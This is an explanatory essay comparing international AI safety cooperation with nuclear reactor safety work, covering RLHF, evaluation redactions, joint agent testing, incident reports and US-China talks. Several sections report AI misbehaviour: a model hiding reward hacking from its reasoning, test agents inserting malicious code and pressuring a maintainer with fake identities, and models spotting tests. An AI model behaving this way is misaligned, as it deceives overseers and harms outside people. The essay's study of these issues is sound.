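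The model then writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. From many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices, usually with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A.

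In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to give strange answers that score well but people would dislike.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of this method in 2017, partly as safety research. A goal such as "be helpful" is hard to write as a formula, and a system that pursues a badly written goal can do damage. People find it much easier to say which of two results is better. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements.

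The method also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and people preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company could therefore please its users more with a model that cost far less to run. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

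Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models safer, but they remain vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's restrictions, as Bucknall and colleagues note. They use RLHF as their example of a capability externality. The developers could hardly have shared only the safety half of RLHF, because the same procedure, with different human choices as input, teaches a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to write a clear e-mail.

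### The risks and research areas that Bucknall and colleagues compare

Bucknall and colleagues assess four risks that a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival. The work might advance the most capable AI systems. It might help the rival catch up, even if the best systems do not improve. It might expose sensitive information about something other than AI, as when a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks requires details of a country's power grid. Finally, the rival might use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

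They apply these risks to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, including companies' safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting a model's weights (its parameters) from theft. Infrastructure is the shared computers and software that safety researchers need. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarizes their reasoning.

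| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms a claim | Low if all sides already know the facts | Possible, such as chip designs or data-centre security | A backdoor could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing methods | Minimal | Little, outside national security topics | States may steer standards to their own advantage |
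| Infrastructure | Possible, but much already exists | Possible, though partners may notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly, if developers chase high scores | Possible, through ways of drawing out a model's full ability | Depends on the subject | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it checks a claim the developer has already made. A verifier would only confirm or refute the claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to find out what the training data was. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. They also expect that helping to develop a verification method would make rivals trust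 it more. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing the method in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols suit international cooperation because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Bucknall and colleagues judge infrastructure and evaluations to be harder to cooperate on, but they don't advise states to avoid doing so.

### How well the ranking holds up

Protocols are, almost by definition, low in risk and limited in value. If both sides write down only what they already know, neither learns anything as unexpected as the fuel that fell out of its cladding at Halden. Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a government cannot use their ranking to determine where cooperation would be most worthwhile.

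The case for verification is also weaker than its ranking suggests. Engineers may need to know a lot about how a chip works to build a verification mechanism into it, and inspectors in a data centre may see how its owner protects it. Much of the technology is immature too. Bucknall and colleagues call formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, severely underdeveloped for language models, and call hardware checks on computing nascent. The American and Russian laboratories had worked together for years but still had their worst difficulties with a similar task, confirming that a country had dismantled a warhead.

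Some evaluations are among the easiest work to share. For example, a test of whether a model invents facts or shows bias involves no military secrets. Projects within each research area seem to differ more than the areas themselves do, so a government would learn more from judging a specific project than from its category.

None of the four areas covers methods for training models to behave well. These methods are a large part of AI safety research, and RLHF suggests they are among the hardest to separate from capability research. None of the institutions that Bucknall and colleagues list is Chinese, and Chinese officials might rank the areas differently. They might see more risk in hardware verification, for example, because American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips.

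### Correlations between safety and capability scores

A statistical approach is to check whether safety scores rise with capability. Ren and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024), named after the practice of presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. For dozens of chat models, they combined each model's scores on general tests, such as those of knowledge and reasoning, into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety test correlated with that score and with the amount of computing used in training.

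One way to calculate such a correlation is to compare rankings. Suppose that five models rank first to fifth on capability, and that on a safety test the second and third change places. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, the correlation is:

1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9

When scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, a developer could expect to improve on the test just by building a more capable model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues found such correlations for many common safety tests. They concluded that these tests could not measure progress on safety beyond what came with capability. They also warned that a low correlation does not make a test good, since a test that measures nothing would also have one.

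The result was a useful warning to people who fund or advertise safety research, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of sharing that research with a rival. The correlations were measured across finished models, and a larger model may do better on both kinds of test because it has learned more. They do not show that a rival who reads a paper on truthful answers will build a more capable model. To find out, researchers would have to train similar models with and without the paper's method and compare their capabilities.

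A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Doctors who use a model need accurate answers, whether the accuracy comes from safety research or from a bigger model. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a more capable model would probably look less safe, because a model that knows more biology is also likely to know more about dangerous viruses.

Some safety properties do not follow capability in a simple way. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, discusses how well models can control what they write in their visible reasoning, which developers read to catch bad behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model current in October 2026, although many of those were newer and more capable. Nobody noticed when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet. Another user replied that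 the model seemed to be an outlier in several ways, so the case shows only that the relationship has exceptions.

### Sharing a training method

Broad categories and correlations don't settle whether safety research can be separated from capability research, so it helps to ask the same three questions about individual pieces of work: what a rival would learn, whether the rival could use it at once, and whether the developer could share the finding while withholding the sensitive part.

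A rival would learn a complete method from a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company with a language model and people to compare answers could start using the method within weeks. The developer could keep its own model and human preference data private, but it could not share the finding without the method, because the finding is that the method works. Even a rival that learned only that the method works would know which approach to try.

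Failures in training are easier to share. In October 2026, Google disclosed one in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which covers one of its frontier models. Developers try to discourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to get a high score without doing the task. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google had accidentally applied its penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well.

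During the run, the model became less likely to mention its shortcuts. According to the passage Cheng quotes from the safety report, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

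A rival can use this warning at once by checking its own training for the same mistake, and Google did not have to share its model, training data or tasks to give the warning. The rival may gain a little capability, since a company that can see its model cheating can also fix the cheating and sell a more reliable product. But the main benefit is a model that people can monitor, which other countries also have reason to want.

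Google could withhold the details that other researchers would need to repeat the experiment. The figures come from one small run at one company, and larger models or other training methods might give different results. A rival could run its own version, but only if it was willing to use computing power to reproduce a mistake it hoped to avoid.

### Sharing a test for hazardous knowledge

A test for hazardous knowledge measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance. Testers ask the model questions that require specialist knowledge, or compare how well people complete a task with and without its help. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the testers did not find the right way to ask. Testers therefore use elicitation techniques, which draw out the model's best performance.

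A rival could learn three things from the full test. The questions and answers may be dangerous, and a government may not want to reveal which steps in making a weapon its experts consider hardest. The scores could guide someone trying to build a model with these abilities. The elicitation techniques may also work just as well on ordinary tasks. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. Some developers of reasoning models later built it into their products.

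That instruction is about as simple as a technical idea can be. Jeffrey Ding argues that rivals can share simple nuclear safety technologies more easily than complex ones. Simplicity is also a problem in AI, because simple capability techniques pass easily to rivals too, and somebody could pass this one on in a single sentence.

Testers can hold back much of the sensitive material by keeping the questions secret, running the test themselves and reporting only whether the model passed a threshold. Google says outside testers examined Gemini 4 Argon for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer can therefore have somebody else check for such risks without publishing the test. Early experiments described by Bucknall and colleagues suggest that evaluators can also run a test in a secure environment that keeps its data private.

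However, a rival who sees only the result has to trust the testers, because it cannot tell whether the questions were too easy or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's knowledge. Two governments could first practise on a harmless subject, such as ordinary chemistry, and compare their methods openly before each ran its own secret questions. They would still have to withhold any elicitation technique that was valuable in itself.

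### Sharing a record of computing use

A tamper-evident record of computing use would reveal much less. In a simple version, a chip or a device attached to it regularly records how much computation the chip has done. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, and the hardware signs each entry with a key that never leaves it. If the owner later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, and an inspector can detect the change.

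The inspector can then compare the record with what the developer has declared. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer who reported half that number would have to explain the difference.

A rival learns from such a record roughly how much a developer has computed and when. This has some strategic value, but it doesn't help anyone train a better model, and the developer can keep the model, its training data and its methods secret. Bucknall and colleagues likewise conclude that methods for confirming how much computing a training run used probably have little bearing on frontier capabilities. Engineers might still have to disclose something about their chips to build the device. Inspectors would also need to look for chips the owner hadn't declared, for example by spot-checking shipments.

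This is the easiest of the three examples to separate from capability research, but recent evidence has made it less useful. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day that better training methods let a model become more capable with the same or less computing, according to the Taiwanese press report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

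An accurate record of computing use could therefore reassure an inspector even while a country's models became much more capable. The record would still be useful, since Kaplan also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a country that wanted to limit its rival's progress would also need other measures, which would probably reveal more than the record would.

Kaplan's statement also has implications for how freely researchers can talk to each other. An idea about training can reach a rival through a conversation, while a chip has to be shipped across a border. Joint work on training methods is therefore riskier if most progress comes from ideas than if it comes from chips.

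The risk of sharing safety research depends partly on what "algorithmic progress" includes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the split may be different at the frontier. If the split is similar there, a developer can discuss a safety problem in general terms with less risk, because a rival that learns the ideas but not the datasets will still lack much of what made the model good.

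### The redactions in METR's report

A dispute in November 2026 over a report on Anthropic showed how hard it can be to share even a measurement. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose AI improves the next AI could advance too fast for people to supervise. According to an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, as well as forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

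METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents these conclusions but opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the research down, as Mowshowitz notes. A rival could use that analysis to decide where to spend its money.

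Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning implies that an assessment like METR's should carry little risk of advancing AI, because it measures a system without improving it. The redactions suggest that the conclusion carries little risk but that the evidence sometimes carries more, because an evaluator may have to reveal what is speeding up research to show that it is speeding up.

A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

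White's letter justifies the secrecy on the grounds that the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The second reason is also a safety argument, since Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down. But both reasons apply to the same pages, so an outsider cannot tell how much the redactions protect the public and how much they protect the company's lead. METR's terms help a little, because they allowed it to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though they have to trust METR's description of it.

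### Capability gains that may be worth sharing

Some safety research is easier to separate from capability research than RLHF is. Google's warning and the computing record would do little to help a rival build a stronger model. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing monitoring systems, the software that watches an AI model for signs of misuse or sabotage, carries less risk than testing the models themselves. Two countries could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to protect model weights from theft, without either describing its own defences.

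A capability externality also matters less when the rival already has the capability or soon will. Any competent laboratory can now find out how RLHF works, so two governments discussing a flaw in it would give away little by mentioning the basic method. Later refinements could be more sensitive. Companies that want to keep a lead have reason to exaggerate how much a disclosure would help a competitor, while officials who want an agreement have reason to understate it. Technical experts from outside both groups could judge this better if they were allowed to see the details.

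Some gains may be worth sharing even with a rival that doesn't yet have them. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have locks because an accidental launch would have harmed Americans too. A country may likewise prefer its rival's AI agents to follow instructions reliably, particularly if those agents work on the internet or with military equipment. But making the agents safer in this way also makes them more useful to the rival. Regulators accepted a similar side effect in reactor research, where joint experiments on molten cores helped some vendors sell their designs.

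This argument is weaker for anything that speeds up AI research itself. A reactor vendor that learns how to keep molten fuel inside the vessel can sell a better plant, but the knowledge does not help it discover the next improvement faster. A method that makes an AI system better at AI research might speed up later discoveries, so sharing even a small improvement could eventually give the recipient a large advantage. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in April 2025, before METR measured such a speed-up at Anthropic, and their four risks do not distinguish gains of this kind from ordinary ones.

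Companies have nevertheless begun to publish capability figures for the sake of safety. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic published its own curve in response. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also released figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power.

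Competitors can learn from these figures how fast a company is moving, but very little about how it does so. A steep curve also shows them that faster progress is possible, which may push them to hurry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to use the figures to slow companies down. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to train past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, which includes methods like RLHF, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable. To close that gap, the companies would have to compare measurements from the later stage too, and these are closer to the information Anthropic removed from METR's report.

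## Joint AI safety work so far, compared with the nuclear arrangements

Since 2023, governments and companies have set up rough AI counterparts to most of the nuclear arrangements. Joint testing, the most developed of these, resembles the international standard problems for reactor codes.

### Joint tests by the network of AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. In November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department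 for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK's AI Security Institute presents the new name as a new focus on the science of evaluation in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

In the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024, members examined one model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared their methods. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and six other members took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The United States did not take part in the second test.

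The same nine took part in the third test, published in July 2025, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes as the largest up to then. It tested AI agents, which are models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. Singapore led one half of the exercise, in which two models worked through about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools, in nine languages including English and Telugu. The tasks gave the models opportunities to leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people in the participating countries checked these judgments in their own languages.

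The better of the two agents passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language, and the other about 35%. The highest pass rates in the earlier test, which used conversations, were about 99%. The two tests used different models and topics, so the results only suggest that models are less safe as agents than in conversation.

The automated judges disagreed with human judges about 23% of the time in one case and 28% in the other, and were more lenient in most languages. These rates are as large as the gap between the two agents' best scores. An institute that relied on an automated judge could therefore get the comparison between two models wrong if the judge were more lenient towards one.

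Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking problems. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each team then varied some settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. Making the models' output more random lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. The testers also found that the models had run into bugs in the testing software on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model would probably have found a way around the bugs, but these two may still have been more capable than their scores suggest.

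These findings resemble the user effect in reactor simulations, where two teams running the same code get different answers. In ISP-50, instruments had recorded when the emergency tanks began to inject water, so each team could see how far off it was. The AI testers have a harder problem because no instrument can measure whether an agent behaved safely, and the human annotators may also disagree with one another.

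The members share tasks, translations, methods and overall results. But they withheld the names of the models they tested, whereas the ISP-50 report names the codes and the teams. Anonymity suited an exercise meant to improve testing methods rather than compare products, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether a developer fixed any problems afterwards.

The tests have influenced the testers' own practice more visibly. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a 2026 meeting in Seoul where the members continued the work. The members now share written guidance on automated testing of language models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Reactor specialists wrote similar guidance to reduce the user effect, but the effect remained a major problem.

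### Incident reports

Two laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to inform the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to alert an authority. The state keeps the reports out of its public records, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

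The California law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer, so an incident involving one of them might fall outside the law.

Both laws focus on events that have already caused harm. The nuclear reporting system also covers near misses, because an event like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse can harm nobody and still show how a later accident will happen. The OECD comes closer to this approach by distinguishing an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. In 2025 it proposed a common reporting format with 29 criteria, which would let people search for similar events in other countries, as the codes attached to nuclear reports do. However, the OECD's monitor gathers cases from news stories,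 so it misses anything journalists do not find out about.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a near miss in which some AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test of hacking ability. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to see what the models could do. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

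UK AISI disclosed the incident within about ten days. In October the institute published a further investigation of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, behaved this way. Anthropic published a separate assessment that called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When UK AISI replayed the scenario, it found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

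This was better than the nuclear practice in two respects. Anyone can read the reports, whereas only registered users can read full reports in the nuclear database. Two organisations with different interests examined the same event, while the first international account of Chernobyl relied on evidence that one government controlled. But the institute investigated its own test and had published voluntarily. A company that found the same behaviour among its customers would have more to lose by disclosing it. The incident would probably not have counted as critical under California law, because nobody was hurt and the model had deceived an outsider rather than its developer.

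It is unclear how much effect the reports have had. The institute announced corrective measures with its first report. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their outputs also more often identified it as a test, so they might behave worse in situations they treat as real. Neither the European nor the Californian law creates a database that foreign developers can search, so a Chinese or Korean company would have to find the published reports on its own.

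### Auditors and peer review

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to an operators' association is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. Nuclear operators share operating experience in a similar way, but they also send teams to inspect one another, which the Forum's members do not do.

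*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for the forum from older industries, four from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from nuclear power. It uses these to make five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. It argues that voluntary schemes can use companies' expertise without burdening them too heavily. The nuclear record supports this, though at Peach Bottom INPO's warnings had little effect until the regulator shut the plant.

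Other proposals would bring in outside auditors. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched an institute to promote independent auditing of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels are useful because the word "audited" alone doesn't specify how thorough the check was. An auditor who reads only the documents a company chooses to hand over could easily miss a hidden change like the one in Halden's software.

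The US government has since pushed American companies in this direction. In August 2026 the White House met the leading developers to review a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know its details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers complained. INPO and WANO keep their findings about a plant confidential, but every operator they review knows the standards. An AI developer outside the selected group could not prepare for the American review.

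On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

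The accord looks more like INPO than WANO. It covers one country, and its six members could meet in one room, like the heads of the American utilities. Like the utilities, the companies have reason to care about each other's mistakes, because a disaster at one could bring severe regulation on all. WANO was founded on the principle that every operator should belong, whatever its government's politics, whereas the accord includes no Chinese or European developer.

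But INPO could also rely on its grades, a common insurer and a regulator that could close a plant. No federal agency licenses AI models in the United States, and the accord does not appear to include a shared grade or an insurer.

The inspectors also differ. INPO borrowed many of its staff from other utilities. They knew the work, and because utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, an engineer from Ohio could spend two weeks at a Pennsylvania plant with little competitive risk to its owner. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that are commercially very valuable to OpenAI. AI companies therefore have good reason to prefer outside auditors, even though these auditors may know less about running a frontier laboratory. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient. By early December the accord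 had not yet produced any audits that could show how well this works.

### A shared research agenda

The NEA's safety committee decides which questions about reactors still need experiments, and its members then pay for some of them. AI researchers have taken the first of these steps. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, and the following month they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The participants included researchers from American and Chinese institutions, so in this respect participation was broader than in the network of government institutes.

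The Singapore Consensus sorts the work into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after deployment. It suggests that competitors should share work in areas of mutual interest, such as ways of checking a model's safety. The second area includes training methods, which are often hard to separate from capability research, so rivals may agree that a question is important and still not share the answer.

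The larger difference from the nuclear committee is money. The Singapore participants had no budget and no procedure for turning a priority into an experiment. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum and their philanthropic partners have put more than $10 million into a fund for safety research outside the companies, which would have paid for about one test at LOFT at 1970s prices. Some researchers have surely worked on the listed problems since 2025, but many would have done so anyway, and it is difficult to identify an experiment that exists because of the consensus.

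The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and from the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. China takes part. The United States backed the first edition but withheld its support from the second, according to *Time*.

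The second edition found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A safe test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave afterwards. For the same reason, the institutes advised making their agents' tasks realistic. The report collects existing research and makes no policy recommendations, so regulators can use it without having agreed to anything. Its weakness is that it appears only once a year. That might be often enough for reactor physics, but within six months of the second edition the British testers had an incident that its experts could not have taken into account.

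### Contact between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 they held another dialogue as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls it the first under that arrangement. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents.

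The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" throughout. This difference is harmless, but the governments also have no public definition of an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

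An alert sent through the channel could stop one government from mistaking an out-of-control AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The reactor incident reports that the two countries have shared for decades serve a different purpose. They arrive later and help engineers elsewhere look for the same fault.

Another part of the dialogue is closer to safety research. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, China would gain some of what members of the institutes' network already share. The US would have to decide how much to disclose about a framework it has not made public.

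Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement came with a way to check compliance. It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place apart from the summit.

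In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military agreement. The American and Soviet governments also cooperated on limited problems while competing fiercely. But trade and finance officials have led the AI talks, and they can give up a safety measure in exchange for something unrelated or drop it when a tariff dispute gets worse. Russian and American scientists moved faster once their governments let the laboratories deal with each other directly. The AI dialogue has no public counterpart to those laboratory contracts, and so far it has produced plans to exchange information but no shared test or known alert.

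### What would take the place of the reactor

Reactor safety researchers pooled their money because they needed facilities that few countries could afford. AI researchers outside the big companies similarly need computing power to train models and run large tests, and access to frontier models, including versions that the developer has not released or has not yet fitted with safety filters.

Governments could buy computing power together, much as they jointly paid for tests at Halden. This would help with questions that researchers can answer by testing smaller models. But some unsafe behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, just as a small pool of corium did not circulate like the melt in a full-size reactor. Reactor engineers had a theory for extrapolating from the small pool to the reactor, while AI researchers mostly have to test the larger model.

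The companies own those models and earn money from them, so they don't need a few million dollars from foreign regulators. LOFT earned nothing, which is why its owner looked for partners. Outside researchers might also find an embarrassing fault or learn how a company trained its model. Developers do gain from giving access, through free expert testing and the goodwill of a government that might otherwise regulate them, but they can get these benefits by dealing with one government at a time.

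giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give early versions of their models to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which will test them before release. Such agreements are more like the Halden Reactor Project's private contracts than its joint programme. The company and one government see the results, and other countries may learn nothing from them.

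Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, so researchers can test it, and other laboratories can repeat their work, without asking the developer. The institutes used two open models for their joint hacking tests. UK AISI found in October 2026 that developers of open protein models can make them safer by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, though later training might undo the effect. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is promoting its open models to other countries, so researchers in rival countries could use these models for common tests. However, researchers can't use open models to find out what an unreleased American model will do.

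A secure site for dangerous tests might be the best candidate for a shared facility. The July incident began at one of the most experienced government institutes, because agents with some filters switched off could reach the open internet. Testing such models safely requires isolated computers, realistic copies of outside networks, and staff who watch the agents closely. Building this alone would be expensive for smaller members of the network, such as Kenya. They could share the cost, as NEA members did for the rigs that none of them wanted to rebuild, but a developer would still have to agree to have its model tested there.
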